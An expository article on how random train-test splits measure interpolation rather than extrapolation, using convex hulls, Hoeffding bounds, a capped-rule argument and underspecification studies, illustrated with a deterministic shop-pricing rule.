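# Interpolation and Extrapolation in Testing Machine-Learning Models: What Random Splits Miss When the Data Follow a Fixed Rule

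## Learned functions, test sets and deterministic rules

Regression is the part of machine learning that predicts numbers. A program takes a table of past cases, each pairing some inputs with one number, and produces a function that predicts that number for new inputs. *Linear Relationships Between Variables*, a chapter of an online LibreTexts statistics textbook, lists typical pairs: the floor area of a house and its value, the age of a car and its resale value, and a firm's yearly advertising and its revenue.

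Interpolation is prediction for new cases that fall among the old ones, and extrapolation is prediction for cases beyond them. A model can interpolate very well and extrapolate very badly, but standard tests measure almost only interpolation. This is excusable when the data are messy and nobody expects exact answers, but less so when a fixed rule, such as a tax schedule, produced every number, because each new case then has one right answer, however large the case is.

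### Choosing a function from a table

Each row of a regression table has inputs x and a target y, which is the value the model should predict. The model is a function f, and its prediction for a row is ŷ = f(x). Training means choosing f from a family of candidate functions so that the predictions come close to the targets in the table.

*Simple Linear Regression*, a lesson from a Penn State statistics course, fits a line to the heights and weights of ten students. The candidate functions are all straight lines, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x, so choosing a function means choosing two numbers, b₀ and b₁. For the line weight = −331.2 + 7.1 × height, in pounds and inches, the squared errors for the ten students add up to 766.5. The line weight = −266.53 + 6.1376 × height reduces the sum to 597.4, and calculus shows that no other straight line gives a smaller one. This line still predicts 120.1 pounds for a student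 who is 63 inches tall and weighs 127 pounds, an error of 6.9 pounds.

A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, but it has thousands or billions of them instead of two. Training it is again a search for settings that make the errors small. Larger families of functions can fit a table more closely, but a closer fit is not always better. *Generalization*, a chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a polynomial of high enough degree passes exactly through every training point, provided that no two rows share the same x. This would be true even if the targets had been shuffled at random, so that the table held no pattern. A perfect fit to the training rows is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has found a pattern.

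### Why models face rows they have not seen

The extreme case is a program that stores the ten students and their weights. It makes no errors on those ten but has no answer for an eleventh. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point with two students preparing for an exam. One memorizes every answer from previous years, while the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns well enough to get 90% right on any paper. The memorizer scores 100% if the exam repeats old questions but may have no answer to new ones, so the exam has to use new questions to show which student understands the subject.

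Machine learning made it a rule early on to keep training and test data separate. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, calls this perhaps the most important rule in the field, one that every first-year undergraduate learns: "you must never train on the data you test with". He worries that modern systems are flexible enough to memorize what they saw in training and repeat it later. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the division of data into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

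To test a model, people usually divide the dataset they have at random rather than collect a second one. This is called a random split. *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates it on measurements of 150 iris flowers. A single command shuffles the rows, keeps 90 for training and holds out 60 for testing. The trained model receives only the inputs of the held-out rows and must predict their targets. Each of these test examples is called a query, and the score comes from comparing the model's predictions with the actual targets.

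A single split leaves fewer rows for training, and with a small table the score depends on which rows happen to land in the test set. Cross-validation deals with both problems by using every row for both training and testing. The tester divides the rows into k groups, called folds, trains the model on all but one of them, and scores it on the fold left out. The tester repeats this until every fold has served once as the test set, then averages the k scores. For classifying iris flowers by species, five-fold cross-validation in scikit-learn gives scores of 0.96, 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, an average of 0.98.

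Most methods have settings that a person must choose, and held-out rows lose their value as a test if they are used to make that choice. Someone who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect used the test set for training. The usual precaution is to choose settings on a separate validation set, or by cross-validation within the training rows, and to leave the test set alone until the end. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* describes the independence of the test sample as a warranty that any leak from test to training breaks.

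### What a test score estimates

We need the idea of a distribution to explain why a model's score on 60 flowers can indicate how well it will do on the next thousand. A distribution, written P here, describes how likely each combination of inputs and target is. The standard assumption is that the rows are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is drawn from the same P and no draw affects another.

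Given that assumption, there is a definite quantity that the tester would like to know. It is the average loss, meaning the average of some measure of error, over an endless supply of further rows from P:

generalization error = E[ loss(y, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody knows P. But the held-out rows are draws from P, and f was fixed before anyone looked at them, so the average loss on those rows is an ordinary sample mean, like the average height in a survey. Its uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rows. The average loss on the training rows can't be treated this way, because f was chosen to make that average small.

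Examples from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and examples from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the ten students in the height table came from one college, more students from that college would be in-distribution for the fitted line, and a class of seven-year-olds would be out-of-distribution. In the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) writes the usual assumption as p_train = p_test and calls any case where the equality fails distribution shift. A random split satisfies the equality because chance alone decides which rows go into each set.

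Dive into Deep Learning states that if the distribution may change between training and testing, nothing follows about generalization without an assumption about how the two distributions are related. Its chapter on *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes models that score very well on test sets and then fail badly in use because the data have changed. The scikit-learn manual notes that the i.i.d. assumption rarely holds in practice. When a dataset has several measurements from each of many patients, for example, a random split puts measurements from the same patient in both the training and test sets, so the manual recommends holding out whole patients instead. The choice of split depends on which new cases the model will have to handle.

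### Three ways to measure error

A tester also has to decide how to add up the errors. Let there be n queries with targets yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, and let ȳ be the mean of the targets. The mean absolute error (MAE), the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and R² are:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A four-row example in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* has targets of 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and predictions of 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The absolute errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, so the MAE is 2/4 = 0.5. Their squares add up to 1.5, which gives a mean of 0.375 and an RMSE of about 0.61. The RMSE is larger because squaring gives more weight to large errors. The error of 1 makes up half of the absolute total but two thirds of the squared total. The targets have a mean of 2.875, and their squared distances from it add up to about 29.19, so R² = 1 − 1.5/29.19,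 or about 0.95.

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the target, such as dollars or pounds. R² has no units. It compares the model with a baseline that ignores the inputs and always predicts the test-set mean. Perfect predictions score 1 and the baseline scores 0. The Penn State lesson states that R² always lies between 0 and 1, which is true there because the lesson scores a least-squares line on the same rows used to fit it (for the ten students, 1 − 597.4/5799.6, or 0.897). On held-out rows, R² has no lower bound and is negative whenever the model does worse than the mean. R² can also be close to 1 even when the model answers every query incorrectly.

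### A relation with scatter and a rule without

Two of the ten students are 69 inches tall, and they weigh 157 and 162 pounds. Another two are 71 inches tall and weigh 156 and 169 pounds. A function returns one output for each input, so no function of height can give all four weights correctly. The best single prediction for the 71-inch pair is 162.5 pounds, which is wrong by 6.5 pounds for each student. Weight also depends on many things that aren't in the table.

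The general form of such a relation, as in NIST's *The explanatory variables are observed without error*, a page of a handbook from the US standards agency, is

y = f(x; β) + ε.

Here β stands for the adjustable numbers, such as the slope and intercept of a line, and ε is a random error that averages zero. The goal is to find f. The model cannot predict ε, so errors of that size are not considered a flaw in it.

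A deterministic rule is a fixed computation with no error term ε, so the same inputs always give the same output. The standard example is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. LibreTexts includes this conversion in its list of pairs and identifies it as the only deterministic one. Penn State's course mentions others, including Ohm's law and the circumference of a circle, but doesn't discuss them further because it is about relations with scatter. That is reasonable when students already know the formula, but a learner may have only the table of values.

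Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, a benchmark of 114 tables whose targets all come from short programs, illustrate that position with a shop price. An item has a base price p, a discount d and a tax rate t, and the customer pays

y = p(1 − d)(1 + t).

For an item at $125 with a 20% discount and 8% tax, the discount takes off $25 and leaves $100, the tax adds $8, and the customer pays $108. Two further rows in the same table might look like this:

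| Base price p | Discount d | Tax rate t | Final price y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | 20% | 8% | $108 |
| $200 | 15% | 10% | $187 |
| $90 | 25% | 5% | $71 |

The last row comes to $70.875, which is rounded to the nearest dollar in the table. Rounding is also a fixed computation, so the rule is still deterministic. The learner is given only the four columns, not the formula or the $100 subtotal used to calculate the $108. The data contain no random error, so any mistakes in the predictions are due to the learner.

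Tables whose outputs follow a fixed rule are common. Cheng and colleagues name pricing, financial rules and physical simulation as sources. Examples include an archive of invoices, a payroll file with the tax due on each salary, and a log of the settings and results of a deterministic simulator. Anyone who has the program behind such a table can just run it, so the interesting case is someone who has only the records and hopes that a model will learn the rule from them.

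Suppose a shop has a few thousand old invoices with final prices up to $200. Someone trains a model on a random 80% of them and tests it on the remaining 20%, and its predictions are within a few cents of the true prices. Next month the shop starts selling an item listed at $500. With a 20% discount and 8% tax, the rule gives a final price of $432. Does the model's accuracy on the held-out invoices show that it has learned the rule, and will it correctly price an item more expensive than any in its training data?

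## What counts as interpolation and what as extrapolation

The $500 item is extrapolation by any definition. Its base price is higher than any on the old invoices, its final price of $432 is more than twice the old maximum, and no earlier sale resembles it. Many queries are harder to classify because they can fall within the old data in one respect and outside it in another.

In their work on time series in the 1940s, Kolmogorov and Wiener used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a random process and "interpolation" for estimating its value between two observations (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*). The difference is obvious when time is the only input. With several inputs, there are at least four ways to define it, and they give different results.

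### Four criteria and a hard case for each

The easiest check takes the inputs one at a time. Let the training rows have inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾, and let q be the inputs of a query. Then q is an interpolation if each of its values lies between the lowest and the highest training value of the same input:

minᵢ xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ qⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for every input j.

Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, call this region the box. It fails to account for combinations of values. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom all the Hispanic patients are between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is inside the box, despite being at least ten years older than any Hispanic patient in the training data.

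The convex hull deals with this case. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, so q is in the hull if there are weights α₁, …, αₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

q = α₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + αₙx⁽ⁿ⁾.

In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. With a single input, it is the interval from the lowest value to the highest, as *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) points out, so it is the same as the box. The 50-year-old patient is outside the hull. If the table has a column with 1 for Hispanic patients and 0 for everyone else, a weighted average can equal 1 in that column only when all the weight is on Hispanic patients, so the average age cannot exceed 40.

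Constructing the convex hull of the training data is infeasible when there are many inputs, but checking whether a single query lies inside it takes little computation. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use a linear-programming solver to search for non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the query a weighted average of the training points. If no such weights exist, the query is outside the hull.

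The hull can include large gaps in the data. If the training points form a ring, their hull includes the ring's center, however large the ring. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures of chemicals, warns that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data. Barbiero and colleagues add that a model may well do better on a point just outside the hull than on one in a sparse region within it. The hull can also include weighted averages that can't exist, such as Yousefzadeh and Cao's example of a person who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer.

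A density criterion excludes the center of the ring. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe interpolation as prediction in regions with "a sufficiently high density of data". Prediction at a point q then counts as interpolation if p̂(q) ≥ c, where p̂ is the estimated density of the training inputs and c is a threshold. A cruder version requires only that a training row lie within some distance r of q.

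Someone has to choose c or r, and also the units. If the shop stores prices in dollars and discounts as fractions, prices of $125 and $126 are 1 unit apart, while discounts of 20% and 90% are only 0.7 apart. A query with a discount far from any in the data can then count as nearer than one whose price differs by only $1. Writing discounts as percentages reverses the order. Changing the units doesn't affect whether a query is inside the box or the hull, because the rows and their weighted averages are converted together.

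Whether a test set counts as extrapolation also depends on the choice of features. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) distinguishes between "statistically" OOD test sets, in which some attribute has a different distribution than in the training data, and "representationally" OOD test sets, which lie outside the training region in a high-dimensional representation of the materials. Of the structures containing magnesium, 76% were in regions that the training data covered well, and R² was much lower for the other 24%.

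The last criterion is based on the target rather than the inputs. A query is an interpolation if its target is within the training range, and an extrapolation if it is higher or lower than every training target. Applying this criterion requires knowing the true target, which a tester has but a shopkeeper with a new item does not. In noisy data, it can also count chance variation as extrapolation. For example, a student of ordinary height may happen to be heavier than anyone in the table. Engelke and colleagues treat inputs more extreme than the training sample and responses beyond the data range as two separate problems, with separate methods.

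### Two unrelated meanings

Machine-learning theorists also say that a model interpolates when it fits its training data with zero error. This meaning does not depend on where a query lies. A polynomial that passes through every training point interpolates in this sense, but using it beyond the last point is still extrapolation. The Penn State line misses training points by several pounds, yet its prediction for a student 70 inches tall is an interpolation, since the table has both shorter and taller students. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two meanings, as does *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021), which notes that a training set has a hull whether or not the model fits it.

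*Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, instead places a prediction in the "domain of interpolation" if it proves accurate. This usage may suit a chemist who wants to map where a model works, but it is useless for a test because it makes "the model fails when it extrapolates" true by definition.

### Do models with many inputs ever interpolate?

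The most common formal definition counts a test point as interpolation if it falls in the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) remarks in an appendix that, under this definition, a model must extrapolate on high-dimensional data even when training and test rows are i.i.d. Balestriero and colleagues developed this into a general argument that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the hull of a training set of any realistic size.

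In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 5% leaves 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its volume. A new random point in the ball is therefore almost certain to be near the edge, where few training points lie farther out to average with.

Their theorem concerns N random points from a d-dimensional ball, plus one more. They state that, as d grows, the probability that the extra point is in the hull of the others tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. The first claim is correct, and their argument needs only that one. As a rough guide, it implies that with 100 inputs, 11 trillion rows would be too few to make a new point likely to fall inside the hull. The second claim is wrong. The older geometric result behind it gives the number of points beyond which it is no longer likely that every point is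 outside the hull of the rest. Beyond that number, at least one point is probably inside the hull of the others, but a particular new point probably isn't.

The chance that a particular new point falls inside the hull equals the share of the ball that the hull fills. According to *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020), filling most of a ball takes roughly d^(d/2) points, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that is 10¹⁰⁰ points. For a cube, the number needed grows only exponentially with d. The correction therefore strengthens the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues.

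By contrast, a new row can be likely to fall inside the box even when there are many inputs. If the new row and the N training rows are drawn independently, the new row has the smallest or largest value of a given input with probability 2/(N + 1). If the d inputs are also independent of each other, the new row is inside the box with probability (1 − 2/(N + 1))^d. For 1,000 training rows and 100 inputs, this probability is 82%.

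Balestriero and colleagues then studied the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cut patches of increasing size from the center of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images were in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and was negligible well below full image size.

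To address the objection that networks don't work with raw pixels, Balestriero and colleagues repeated the count on the features of ResNet-18, a network that turns each image into 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were in the hull of a million training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Networks of this kind classify test images well, and the researchers conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of performance.

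Points outside the convex hull of the training set can be close to it or far from it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured this distance for the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, all of which are outside the hull, by computing the nearest weighted average of training images to each one. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull. Two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, and the hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, so the farthest image is outside by about a quarter of the diameter. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values in all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude, so the real test images are much closer to the hull than arbitrary pixels would be. Yousefzadeh calls this extrapolation "to some moderate degree".

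Test rows can fall outside the hull in tables too, although tables usually have fewer columns than images have pixels. Yousefzadeh and Cao found 52% of test rows outside the hull in a census dataset for predicting income, and 54% in a financial-risk dataset with 23 inputs. In health records with 23 inputs and more than 800,000 training rows, 15% were still outside. The shop's invoices have only three inputs, so most of a random test set would be inside the hull.

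### Distance and representation

Hull membership does help somewhat in predicting errors. Barbiero and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on 109 datasets and scored them with F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Random forests averaged 0.88 on test points inside the hull and 0.82 on those outside. The averages were 0.85 and 0.76 for support vector machines, and 0.82 and 0.78 for logistic regression. However, points inside the hull also tend to be closer to training data, so the comparison can't show whether hull membership or distance made the difference.

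Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied directly to Balestriero and colleagues by separating hull membership from distance to the training images. The experiment used networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and represent each image as 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 numbers into a smaller set and then reconstructed them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images were in the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half were, so test images inside and outside the hull could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether the classifier was right, while hull membership added little and did so unreliably.

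The result for distance seems the more important of the two. Compression is almost enough by itself to put points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions make many corners look like interior points. The link between distance and errors, however, also held in the original 128 numbers, without compression.

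Both sides can be right about the hull because whether a point lies inside it depends on how the inputs are represented. If the training points are at 0° and 90° on a unit circle, a query at 45° is halfway between them when each point is described by its angle. In horizontal and vertical coordinates, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is about (0.71, 0.71), which is not on the line segment between the training points. Bonnasse-Gahot gives similar examples with curves and rings.

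Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, judged that "both accounts are probably right". On this view, most predictions of deep networks are outside the hull of the raw inputs but close to interpolation on the manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which natural data lie. Freeborn expects networks to do badly beyond that surface. Freeborn also recounts an experiment by Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so the last digit of 7 would be outside the range seen in training.

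A model won't necessarily fail outside the hull either. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds for predictions well outside the training region, and the region they cover can even grow with the number of inputs, provided the function is smooth enough and becomes smoother in its later inputs. The bounds depend on these smoothness assumptions, and Engelke and colleagues point out that any guarantee where there are no data has to come from an added assumption.

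### Large inputs and large outputs

All of this concerns inputs, and the target can behave quite differently. Consider the rule y = x₁x₂ and the training rows (10, 2) and (2, 10), which both have the target 20. Their midpoint, (6, 6), is in the hull, and its target is 36. The query (20, 0.5) has a first input twice as large as any in training, but its target is only 10. A third training row, (1, 1) with target 1, makes the training range 1 to 20 and gives four queries four different profiles:

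| Query | Target | Inside the box | In the hull | Within 1 unit of a training row | Target in training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 36 | yes | yes | no | no |
| (9, 9) | 81 | yes | no | no | no |
| (10, 1.9) | 19 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (20, 0.5) | 10 | no | no | no | yes |

The query (9, 9) is outside the hull because its inputs add up to 18. No training row has a sum above 12, so no weighted average of the rows does either. The query (10, 1.9) is also outside the hull. A weighted average has a first input of 10 only if all the weight is on the row (10, 2), and then its second input is 2, not 1.9.

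The shop's rule has the same feature. Leaving tax aside, a $400 item at 50% off costs $200, and so does a $200 item with no discount. The sale halfway between them, a $300 item at 25% off, costs $225. A sale above $200 can therefore lie inside the convex hull of an archive that contains only invoices up to $200.

Zhu and Burer combine the two kinds of limit by taking the hull of inputs and outputs together. A query and its predicted output must then be a weighted average of complete training rows, including their targets. This rules out any output above the largest training target, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Zhu and Burer trained models on samples from seven known functions, searched for the input with the lowest predicted value, and compared the prediction there with the truth. They ran 37,800 experiments, restricting the search to different regions. With the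 box's median error set to 1, errors on uniformly sampled data ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 across the functions for the ordinary hull, and from 0.09 to 1.02 for the joint hull. Part of the joint hull's advantage probably comes from the task, because a search for the lowest prediction tends to find places where the model's output is implausibly low.

### Quasiconvex rules

For some rules, a target higher than every training target does put the query outside the hull of the inputs. Linear rules are the simplest. Let g(x) = w·x + b, and let M be the largest training target. If q is in the hull, then q = Σ αᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾, and because the weights add up to 1,

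g(q) = Σ αᵢ g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = Σ αᵢ y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ M.

So a query with a target above M cannot be in the hull.

The same holds for a much larger class. A function g is quasiconvex if its value at any point between u and v is never more than the larger of its values at u and v:

g(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ max(g(u), g(v)) for all u and v and every t from 0 to 1.

To prove the result, let S be the set of all inputs x with g(x) ≤ M. If u and v are in S, then by the inequality, every point between them is too, so S is convex. S contains all the training inputs, since none of their targets exceeds M. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains the training inputs, so it lies inside S. A query with g(q) > M is outside S and therefore outside the hull.

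Every convex function is quasiconvex, including x₁² + x₂² and the largest of several inputs. Any nondecreasing function of a linear rule is also quasiconvex, such as a linear rule followed by rounding. With a single input, any rule that never decreases is quasiconvex, such as a tax schedule in which tax never falls as income rises. The converse of the result is false. Under the rule x₁ + x₂, the query (10, 1.9) is outside the hull of the three training rows above, but its target of 11.9 is below the maximum of 12.

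The product of two positive inputs is not quasiconvex, as (6, 6) shows. It satisfies the reverse inequality, with "at least the smaller" in place of "at most the larger", because the region where x₁x₂ ≥ c lies above a hyperbola and is convex. For this rule and for the shop price, a query whose target is *below* every training target must lie outside the hull.

Whether (6, 6) lies inside the hull also depends on the scale of the inputs. With u₁ = log x₁ and u₂ = log x₂, the product is e^(u₁ + u₂), which is an increasing function of a sum and hence quasiconvex. The midpoint of (10, 2) and (2, 10) on the log scale is about (4.47, 4.47), whose product is 20, and (6, 6) is now outside the hull. A tester who trains a model on the rows with low targets and queries it on the rest knows that the queries are beyond the training range of the target, but has to measure how far their inputs have also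 moved, because that depends on the rule and the scale.

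## Why a random split cannot reveal extrapolation failure

The shopkeeper's model priced the held-out invoices to within a few cents, but this doesn't show whether it will price the $500 item correctly. The split was random, so the held-out invoices come from the same distribution as the training invoices, and hardly any have a price above the highest one in the training data. Two models that differ only above that price therefore get nearly the same held-out score.

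### What a held-out score guarantees

Suppose that every query has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let E be the model's generalization error and Ê its average loss on m held-out rows. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the two are far apart:

P(|Ê − E| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2m)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 held-out rows. So if a model answers 90% of those rows correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is between 85.7% and 94.3%. The margin is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 rows and 27 points with 26 rows.

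The bound holds for any distribution and any model, as long as the test rows are independent draws that played no part in choosing the model. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison state the same conditions and give an approximate interval for tests of at least 30 rows:

Ê ± z √(Ê(1 − Ê)/m),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It is often narrower than Hoeffding's. For a model with 10% errors on 1,000 rows, the margin is 1.9 points.

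Both formulas concern an average over the distribution that the test rows came from. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call this guarantee narrow because it doesn't extend to data from any other distribution. If the shop keeps selling the same kinds of goods at similar prices, the held-out score is a sound forecast of the model's average error.

### How often a random query exceeds the training range

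Take n training rows and one query from a random split, and assume that no two targets are equal. Chance alone decided which of these n + 1 rows became the query, so the row with the largest target is as likely to be the query as any other. The probability that the query's target is above every training target is therefore

1/(n + 1).

This holds for any distribution, and ties can only lower the figure. A typical TabularMath experiment splits 128 rows into 102 for training and 26 for testing, so n = 102 and the figure is 1/103, or about 1%.

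The 26 test queries contain an average of about 0.25 targets (26/103) above the training range. A test set contains such a target only if it includes the largest of the 128 targets, which happens 26 times out of 128, or about 20% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help. If a tester splits 2,048 rows in the same proportions, the 410 test queries still contain an average of only about 0.25 such targets.

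Cross-validation holds out every row once, including the one with the largest target. But with five folds and 128 rows, on average only about 1.2 of the 128 predictions are for targets above the training range.

The few queries that exceed the range usually exceed it by very little. If 128 final prices are scattered uniformly between $0 and $200, the highest is on average $1.55 above the second highest. The $432 sale is $232 above the old maximum, and a model can be accurate $1.55 beyond the range without being accurate $232 beyond it.

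### The capped rule

Let f be the rule that produced the data and M the largest training target. Now consider a function that follows the rule perfectly up to M and never goes higher:

g(x) = min(f(x), M).

If the most expensive training invoice is for $200, g prices the $125 item at $108, which is correct, and the $500 item at $200 instead of $432. It makes no errors on the training rows. On a random split, it is wrong only when a query's target is above M, so its expected accuracy is

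1 − 1/(n + 1) = 102/103 ≈ 99%.

In about four out of five such splits, no query is above M, so g scores 100%, the same as the true rule. If every query is above M, g scores 0%, while the true rule still scores 100%.

The cap is one example of a function h that agrees with f wherever f(x) ≤ M. Above M, another such function could double the right answer or always return zero. For any such h and a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization errors of f and h differ by at most P(y > M), which averages 1/(n + 1) over random draws of the n training rows. With 1,638 training rows, that average is 0.06 percentage points, too small a difference to detect reliably with any realistic test set.

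A validation set drawn at random has the same weakness, so tuning the model on one doesn't help either. The model's predictions above M then depend on its inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that determine which of the functions fitting the data a learning method returns. For example, Cheng and colleagues note that the four tree ensembles they tested, a popular kind of model for data in tables, cannot predict a value above the largest training target.

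The bound does not hold for squared error, which has no upper limit. Suppose the archive has one $5,000 invoice and the rest are below $200. If that invoice is in the test set, the capped rule misses it by more than $4,800, and the RMSE will be very large. But an 80/20 split puts the invoice in the training set four times out of five. The training range then extends to $5,000, and the test set contains nothing above it.

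### Models that tie on held-out data and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is an epidemic simulated from a standard model with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. They fitted the same model that had generated the data, so they only had to find the right β and D.

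Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 day and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, or about 3% in the first case and 40% in the second.

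In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure returned depended on the search's starting value of D. The training data were small numbers, and the peak to be predicted was much larger. Holding out a random fifth of the early days would not have distinguished the two fits.

They found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

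D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut scores better than the right solution, as when a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. When the data follow a deterministic rule, that rule has zero error on every split, so no shortcut can score better. But many wrong functions can come so close to zero error that the score doesn't distinguish them from the rule.

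In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on held-out data was above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law says is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

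To find out which law the predicted forces followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for an explicit formula that reproduces the data. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they trained a comparison model directly on the masses, velocities and positions, symbolic regression recovered the correct law for every sample.

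The comparison model had an advantage, because a light planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and so is hard to infer from positions. But three of the five formulas also left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation. The experiment tests transfer to a new task rather than to larger targets, but it still shows that even an R² of 0.9999 on held-out orbits is poor evidence that a model can apply the law that produced them.

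### Do better held-out scores go with better extrapolation?

Someone can write down the capped rule, but a training procedure might not produce anything like it. Among the models people train in practice, those with better held-out scores may also do better on other data. If so, a random split would be a useful guide to extrapolation even though almost none of its test points require it.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to deep networks, and compared each model's accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. On most of the image datasets, the two accuracies fell almost on a straight line after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the percentage scale. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the line had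 an R² of 0.997. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies on tabular data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumors in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

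Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, interpret the lines differently. They confirm that most leading OOD datasets show the pattern, but they regard it as a flaw in the datasets. They argue that a test of robustness should include changes that make shortcuts fail, and they derive conditions under which a change does this and the line disappears.

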